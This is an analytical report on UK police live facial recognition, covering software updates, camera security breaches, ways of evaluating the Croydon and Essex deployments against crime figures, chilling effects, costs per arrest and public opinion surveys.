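The Police National Database shows the risks of both updating facial recognition software and leaving it outdated. A 2021 update to its search algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests the following year. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the same tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and results that varied between racial groups. The database was later running version 5.5 of the software when the supplier had reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home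 Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The supplier says the newer versions are more accurate and much less biased, but the operator should test this before switching.

A force can treat each update as a new product. It first replays its stored test footage through the old and new versions with the same watchlist. It then sets the new version's threshold to give an acceptable false alert rate for every group. Next, it can run the two versions side by side for a few deployments, with officers acting only on alerts from the old one. The force should record the version and threshold with every alert, so that an auditor can tell which system produced it.

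### Lost connections and intruders

A system can also fail because the connections between its parts fail. OSAC compares cameras wired to an on-site computer with remote cameras that send video to a central server. A central server makes it easier to manage the watchlist and add cameras, but recognition stops for any camera whose link fails. If each of 200 cameras is connected 99 per cent of the time, an average of two are offline at any moment. An edge computer can keep analysing video without a link, but its alerts may not reach anyone.

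A computer that loses its connection may also keep using an outdated watchlist, including people the police have since found or cleared. It should stop matching when the list expires. Late alerts should show when the event happened, so that the control room doesn't send officers after someone who has already left. The control room also needs a regular signal from every camera and a screen that distinguishes "no alerts" from "no connection".

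Outsiders have repeatedly gained access to large numbers of cameras. In March 2021, intruders reached the live feeds of about 150,000 cameras belonging to customers of Verkada, an American company, including hospitals, schools and jails. In January 2025, Wired reported that misconfigured Motorola license plate readers in the United States had left live video and vehicle records open on the internet. In December 2025, 404 Media reported a similar exposure of at least 60 cameras made by Flock. South Korean police announced in late 2025 that they had arrested four people suspected of breaking into some 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Many of those cameras had simple passwords.

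If someone breaks into the system, the immediate harm is to the people on camera, whom the intruder can watch or follow. A leaked watchlist could warn suspects or reveal the name of a missing child. An intruder who controls the system might also delete evidence or disable a camera's view before a crime without the control room seeing anything unusual. Test walks and reference pictures therefore help detect sabotage as well as dirt on the lens.

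Most defences are ordinary computer security measures. Cameras should be on a separate network that nobody can reach directly from the internet. Every user, including the supplier's engineers, needs an individual account with a second login step, and nobody should have access to more cameras than the job requires. The Verkada intrusion shows why, because breaking into one company's systems gave the intruders access to the cameras of thousands of customers. The operator should keep a list of every device and replace those that no longer receive security fixes.

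Operators need to install security fixes quickly, but changes to a recognition algorithm need weeks of testing. If a supplier bundles the two, the operator must either leave a known vulnerability unpatched or run software whose error rates nobody has measured. The contract should require the supplier to deliver them separately.

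## Measuring the effect on crime and on the public

A system can reliably find wanted people for years without changing the amount of crime. Claims that it produces alerts, leads to arrests and makes streets safer each need their own evidence, and the later claims are much harder to prove. Police announcements tend to present each as following from the last.

### Alerts, arrests, convictions and less crime

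| Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software matched a face to the watchlist | Whether the match is right and whether police had reason to act |
| Arrest | Officers found the person and had grounds to detain them | Guilt, and whether officers would soon have found the person anyway |
| Conviction | A court found the person guilty, or the person admitted it | Whether the case needed the cameras |
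| Less crime | Fewer people became victims | Whether the cameras were the cause |

In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police tried out lamp-post cameras, live facial recognition had led to 249 arrests since 2024 by early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Of those arrested, 193 were charged or cautioned. This 78 per cent share is high, but many people on a London watchlist are already wanted by a court when a camera detects them, and not everyone who is charged is convicted.

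An arrest is worth more if the person would otherwise have stayed free for a long time. One woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault. A man arrested while under a sexual harm prevention order had missed an appointment at the police station about three months earlier, and officers might well have found him without a camera. An evaluator could measure how much sooner cameras lead to arrests by comparing how long each person had been wanted with how long similar people stay wanted in boroughs without cameras.

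The types of offence behind the arrests also matter. Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, argues that police mainly use the technology to arrest people for theft, not violence, and do not use it to find missing people. The Metropolitan Police tends to highlight arrests for rape and kidnapping. Its *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* attributes a third of the pilot's early arrests to violence against women and girls. Both descriptions could be true of the same arrests, and a full table of offences would be more informative than either.

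### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture at the north and south ends of Croydon's high street. Staff monitored the pictures remotely and switched the cameras on only when officers were on the ground. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, more than 470,000 passes in front of the cameras, one false alert and 173 arrests, 37 of them for breaching conditions set by a court. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent.

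The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests imply about 101 hours of camera use, or a little over four hours per operation. That is just over 2 per cent of the roughly 4,370 hours in the six months. If the cameras caused the whole fall in crime, their effect must have lasted well beyond the hours when they were running.

The effect could have lasted in two ways. Offenders might have stayed away because they did not know when the cameras were on (deterrence), or the people arrested might have been in custody and unable to offend (incapacitation). Suppose the area recorded 2,000 crimes in the earlier six months, an invented figure because the announcement gives percentages without counts. A fall of 10.5 per cent would be 210 crimes, or about 1.2 for each of the 173 people arrested. If arrests were spread evenly over the pilot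 and everyone arrested was held until it ended, each person would have spent three months in custody on average. For incapacitation to explain the whole fall, each would otherwise have had to commit a crime in those few streets about every ten weeks. That is believable for a prolific shoplifter but much less so for a man wanted over a single offence years ago, and many of the 173 were presumably released on bail.

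Supporters and opponents have drawn opposite conclusions from the pilot. A writer in The Spectator Australia thought the falls in crime "likely represent the deterrent effect of the cameras", while one in UnHerd (2026) thought the expansion that followed was unlikely to prevent any crime. Neither writer had data from a comparison area. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force gave no evidence linking the fall in violence against women and girls to facial recognition.

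### Other explanations for the fall

Crime may have been falling across London. The city had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, and the Commissioner partly credited facial recognition, along with detective work and action against organised crime. Murder is too small a share of recorded crime to indicate the trend in Croydon's shops, but a citywide fall in any offence must have had causes other than two sets of lamp-post cameras. The force holds figures for the rest of Croydon and for London over the same six months but did not include them in its announcement. Either would have made the 10.5 per cent figure far easier to judge.

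Croydon was also a crime hotspot, which is why the force chose it. Places with an unusually bad year tend to have a more ordinary one next, whatever the police do. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes almost any measure introduced where crime is worst look more effective than it is.

Police on foot can also deter crime without any software, and specialist and neighbourhood teams were on the street throughout every operation, talking to the public and responding to alerts. Biometric Update reports a similar claim about facial recognition in Sussex, where areas using it recorded nearly 10 per cent fewer offences, but those deployments were part of a winter campaign that also increased patrols.

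The force had already used facial recognition vans in Croydon during the earlier year, and their success was one of its reasons for choosing the borough. The 10.5 per cent figure is therefore the difference between a period with lamp-post cameras and a period with some van deployments. The effect of facial recognition itself could be larger or smaller.

Recorded crime can also change when the actual amount of crime stays the same. Shops may report fewer thefts if they expect no response, and when officers catch people breaking court orders, they may record offences that would otherwise have been missed.

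After three months the force said the pilot had "helped drive down" crime in Fairfield, the central ward, by 12 per cent. If the later figure covers the same streets and the two quarters had similar amounts of crime, crime fell by about 9 per cent in the second quarter. The difference could be noise, but it is still a reason not to treat a pilot's first result as settled. In June the force announced more static cameras, "building on the success" of Croydon.

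### The Cambridge study in Essex

University of Cambridge researchers conducted three studies of Essex's system between January and June 2025, according to Biometric Update. The studies examined its accuracy, who appears on watchlists, and whether deployments affect crime levels. Big Brother Watch says the crime study found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments, and calls the technology ineffective.

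That conclusion is stronger than the finding, because the campaign group's statement gives no margin of error and the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The effect of van deployments is hard to measure because they are short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten crimes a day normally occur in the streets around a van and the van stays for six hours. About 2.5 crimes would occur in that time, or 100 over 40 deployments. A 10 per cent fall would prevent ten of them, but a count of 100 typically varies by about ten by chance. A study of this size would have roughly one chance in six of detecting the fall. The vans would have to cut crime by 28 per cent for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

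Counting crimes over the following days or weeks gives a larger sample, but the effect of a few hours with a van has probably faded by then. Other policing can also distort the results. Essex Police's Operation Guardian put more than 25,000 hours of visible patrols into 15 hotspots, in towns including Southend, Chelmsford, Clacton and Harlow. *Targeted patrols of Essex crime hotspots lead to 353 arrests* (Cable, 2026) reports an 11 per cent fall in violence. An evaluator may credit the vans with the patrols' work if both visit the same streets, or miss a real effect of the vans if the patrols go to the comparison streets. The 11 per cent figure has the same weakness as Croydon's and is almost the same size, though Operation Guardian relied on foot patrols.

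Essex Police responded at length to the Cambridge research on accuracy and bias. The force began its response by claiming that live facial recognition helps forces "prevent crime", but did not mention the crime study. It could fairly have argued that a null result from short deployments is weak evidence of failure. But the result is not evidence of success either, and a force that gives prevention as a reason for scanning crowds ought to discuss the one study of prevention it commissioned.

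The Cardiff University team that evaluated South Wales Police's first deployments also could not quantify crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

### Ordinary cameras and number-plate readers

Researchers have studied ordinary CCTV for much longer than live video analytics. In 2019 Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined the results of 76 evaluations that had comparison areas. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras, relative to similar places without them, and the effect was largest in car parks. *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reviews that work and later research. Cameras monitored live cut crime by about 15 per cent, while cameras that only recorded had no significant effect. Schemes that combined cameras with other measures, such as directed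 patrols or better street lighting, cut crime by about 34 per cent. Violent crime as a whole did not fall significantly.

Of the 12 controlled evaluations since 2019, six found significant reductions in crime, and four of those six tested cameras together with other measures. Two studies of CCTV paired only with another police technology, either plate readers or gunshot detectors, found no reduction.

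These results make deterrence in Croydon plausible, because the combination of cameras, live monitoring and officers on the street has worked elsewhere. They also mean that the face matching may have contributed nothing. Even if the whole 10.5 per cent were a real effect, it would be no larger than what monitored cameras achieve without face matching.

Number-plate readers are a closer parallel to live facial recognition because they also check everyone who passes against a list, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. In Virginia, Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to some of 30 crime hotspots. Crime did not fall measurably in those hotspots, but the patrols were brief and the trial was small. In Mesa, Arizona, Bruce Taylor, Christopher Koper and Daniel Woods (2012) compared officers using the readers with officers checking plates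 by hand. The readers checked about eight times as many plates and led to more arrests and more recovered cars, but vehicle theft fell only where officers checked by hand, perhaps because those officers were more visible, and the fall was brief.

Piza concludes that well-designed experiments consistently find no deterrent effect from plate readers beyond that of the patrol itself. Plate readers give only modest help with investigations. In one large agency, detectives recorded using them in 5 to 7 per cent of eligible cases, and the readers helped to clear about 19 per cent of those, or roughly one eligible case in a hundred.

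Results are more encouraging for control rooms that combine camera feeds, number-plate reads and other data, and send officers in response. In Chicago, researchers associated the opening of such centres with falls of 3 to 17 per cent across ten categories of serious crime. Piza warns that the studies cover only a few cities and that the centres work in widely different ways.

The broadest study of facial recognition is by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), who compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020. Rates of violent felonies and homicide fell in cities whose police adopted the technology, relative to the trend in the others. Most of those police forces searched for suspects' faces after a crime rather than scanning crowds, so the study is better evidence for retrospective searches than for live cameras on vans and lamp posts. Other changes may also have contributed to the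 fall, since cities choose when to adopt the technology, and a department that buys it may hire analysts and change its patrols in the same year.

### When success means fewer arrests

In 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, calls deterrence the primary goal and says it is better than trying to catch people "on the quiet". This is a sensible aim, since preventing a crime spares its victim. But it makes the number of arrests useless as a measure of success, because perfect deterrence would keep every wanted person away and leave police with no one to arrest.

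*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police's station trial did not lead directly to any arrests. The cameras may have deterred offenders, but a broken system would also produce no arrests. If many arrests show that cameras catch criminals and few arrests show that they deter them, no result can count against the cameras. A force that claims deterrence therefore has to specify the crime figures, the streets and the comparison in advance.

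### A difference-in-differences example

Evaluators usually allow for a wider trend by using difference-in-differences. They measure the change in the area with cameras and the change in a similar area without them, then compare the two. All the numbers here are invented except the 10.5 per cent.

| | Crimes a year earlier | Crimes during the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | 2,000 | 1,790 | −10.5% |
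| Comparison area | 3,000 | 2,760 | −8.0% |

If the area with cameras had followed the trend in the comparison area, it would have had

2,000 × (2,760 ÷ 3,000) = 1,840 crimes

The area with cameras had 1,790 crimes, 50 fewer than expected from the trend in the comparison area, so the estimated effect of the cameras is a fall of 2.7 per cent instead of the 10.5 per cent given by a simple before-and-after comparison. If crime in the comparison area had risen by 2 per cent, the same 1,790 would have meant a fall of 12.3 per cent, and the before-and-after figure would have understated the effect.

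The estimate is also uncertain. If crimes occur independently, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. But crimes cluster, as when one burglar breaks into several homes in a week, so the true interval is wider.

The method assumes that, without the cameras, crime would have changed in the same way in the camera area and the comparison area. An evaluator can test this by checking whether crime rose and fell together in both areas over several earlier years. The comparison area should not be next to the camera area, because offenders may move there, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are. It is better to count crime in the neighbouring streets separately and report whether it rose.

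### How many sites a trial would need

Comparing one area that has cameras with one that doesn't is not enough, because something else may affect crime in either area, such as a shop closing or a gang leader going to prison. A trial with many sites averages out such events, and assigning the cameras at random stops the police from choosing places where crime was about to fall anyway.

The number of sites depends on how much crime changes from year to year at one site compared with another. If *σ* is the standard deviation of those changes, measured on a logarithmic scale, a trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs about

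15.7 × *σ*² ÷ (ln 0.9)²

sites with cameras, and as many without. The bottom of the fraction is 0.0111.

| Typical variation in yearly change | Sites with cameras | Sites without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 15% | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 20% | 57 | 57 | 114 |

The crime count at a site with only 100 crimes in each period would vary by about 14 per cent by chance, so small sites or rare offences soon put a trial in the lower rows. Detecting a 5 per cent fall takes about four times as many sites, and Croydon was only one site.

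London could run a trial of this size. The Metropolitan Police already ranks the whole city by crime and deploys live facial recognition (LFR) several times a week. *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* states that the new static cameras will not stay permanently in one place and that the force will work with councils to identify more areas. The force could list 64 suitable hotspots, randomly choose 32 to get cameras in the first year, and install cameras at the others later. All 64 sites should receive the same number of officers, or the trial will again measure the effect of patrols. A third group of 32 sites with neither cameras nor extra officers would show the effect of the patrols alone.

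### Behaviour at protests and in public places

Deterrence means that people change what they do because they think somebody is watching, and this probably affects more than just offenders. Computer Weekly reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described an earlier ambition for the criminal justice system in which "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She compared it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. Cameras may affect wanted people more than others because wanted people have more to fear from them. But anyone who believes that cameras strongly deter crime has little reason to dismiss a chilling effect on the public without considering it.

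The evidence for chilling effects comes mostly from asking people what they would do, and people often do not act on their answers. In a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the Mayor, 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Interviews provide more detail but cover fewer people. Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues later interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe who described censoring themselves and avoiding contacts because of state surveillance, though in both countries opponents of the government face dangers that British demonstrators do not. University of Birmingham researchers who studied European trials warn of an "incremental and insidious removal" of the conditions for basic freedoms. Counting the crowd at one event could not test that warning, because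 it concerns the cumulative effect of many small steps.

During a 2019 trial in Romford, officers stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed a camera, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he argued with them. Essex Police now tell the public that avoiding a deployment is not in itself a reason for officers to approach anyone.

According to Statewatch, the Metropolitan Police put facial recognition cameras in Camden in May 2026, where people on their way to the "Unite the Kingdom" march were likely to pass. Researchers can't measure a chilling effect from the turnout, because nobody knows how many people would have come without the cameras. For a better estimate, they could survey members of several campaign groups, tell a randomly chosen half that police will use facial recognition at a coming event, and later ask everyone whether they went. On shopping streets, they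 could use automatic pedestrian counters to compare days with and without cameras. Neither study would be expensive, and the second could use the same sites as the crime trial.

### Who gets scanned

Police put the cameras where recorded crime is high and crowds are large, so some Londoners pass them every week and others never do. Croydon fits Garbett's claim of disproportionate use against ethnic minorities, because about 23 per cent of its residents were black in the 2021 census, compared with 13.5 per cent across London. Westminster, where police scanned more than a million faces in 2025, does not fit the claim, because about 8 per cent of its residents were black. But the makeup of Westminster's residents is a poor guide to who walks through the West End, and people scanned near home every week bear a different burden from those scanned on a day out.

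Westminster's 34 deployments that year led to 147 arrests, or one for about every 6,800 faces scanned, while Croydon's static cameras produced one for every 2,700. Police therefore have to choose between scanning as few people as possible per arrest, which favours Croydon's approach, and spreading the scanning across neighbourhoods, which favours Westminster's. A crime map does not settle this choice, because it partly reflects where officers have patrolled and what victims report.

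In the United States, Johnson and colleagues (2022) associated police facial recognition with a wider gap between black and white arrest rates, but their 2024 study found no widening for violent offences.

### Officer time and cost per arrest

The Commissioner has said that a two-hour operation in a busy, high-crime area might produce 15 arrests. At the average arrest rate in Croydon, two hours would produce between three and four. Even that is quick, but the rate is based on the hours the cameras were on rather than the hours officers worked.

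If ten officers attended each Croydon operation and an hour of an officer's time cost £50 (both figures are assumptions), the 101 hours of operations would take 1,010 officer-hours, or about six hours and £290 per arrest. This excludes planning, equipment, software and the hours needed to take each person into custody. Operation Guardian's patrols in Essex made 353 arrests in 25,000 hours, or one every 71 hours. The camera operations took far less time per arrest, but the comparison is unfair to the patrols, which were there to prevent crime and reassure people. It also leaves out the work police had already done to identify the people on the watchlist.

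Cost per arrest depends heavily on the place. British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that led to no arrests. The government plans to spend £11.6 million on live facial recognition and £26 million on a national facial recognition system, according to Policing Insight, and to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50. The first ten vans could go to the busiest streets with the most wanted people. Later ones will go to quieter places, where each arrest probably costs more, so Croydon's results are a poor basis for budgeting for the new vans.

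A fair evaluation would compare this spending with the best alternative use of the money. Officers could spend the same six hours visiting wanted people's last known addresses, and a force could test this by randomly splitting a list of wanted people between address visits and video analytics.

### Public opinion

Police leaders often say that the public backs their use of facial recognition, and the main survey supports this claim. The Home Office surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales in January 2025. Sixty-four per cent supported police use of the technology to some degree, 11 per cent opposed it, and about a quarter did neither. With a sample of this size, the sampling error on the 64 per cent is only one or two percentage points.

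The wording of a survey question matters more than the sampling error. "Police use of facial recognition" includes searching custody photographs for a murder suspect, and a person can support that while objecting to a van that scans every shopper. In the London Policing Ethics Panel's survey, 57 per cent found live use acceptable in general, but the share rose to 83 per cent for finding serious offenders and fell to about half for minor crimes. If Garbett is right that most arrests are for theft, 83 per cent is the wrong figure to quote for public support.

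A petition's signature count is a poor substitute for a survey. In about five years, fewer than 54,000 people had signed Big Brother Watch's petition against the Metropolitan Police's cameras, but this does not show that everyone else approves of them, because most people never sign petitions.

University of Essex researchers questioned 115 members of the public and 20 local businesses in the summer of 2025, partly during deployments, and analysed about 1,060 online comments. According to Essex Police's summary of the results, trust in the police was the strongest reason for support and concern about privacy was the main obstacle, while some businesses worried about frightening customers. Online comments were more critical than the answers on the street. Neither group represents the county, because angry people are more likely to comment online and interviewers at deployments would have missed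 anyone who avoided the cameras.
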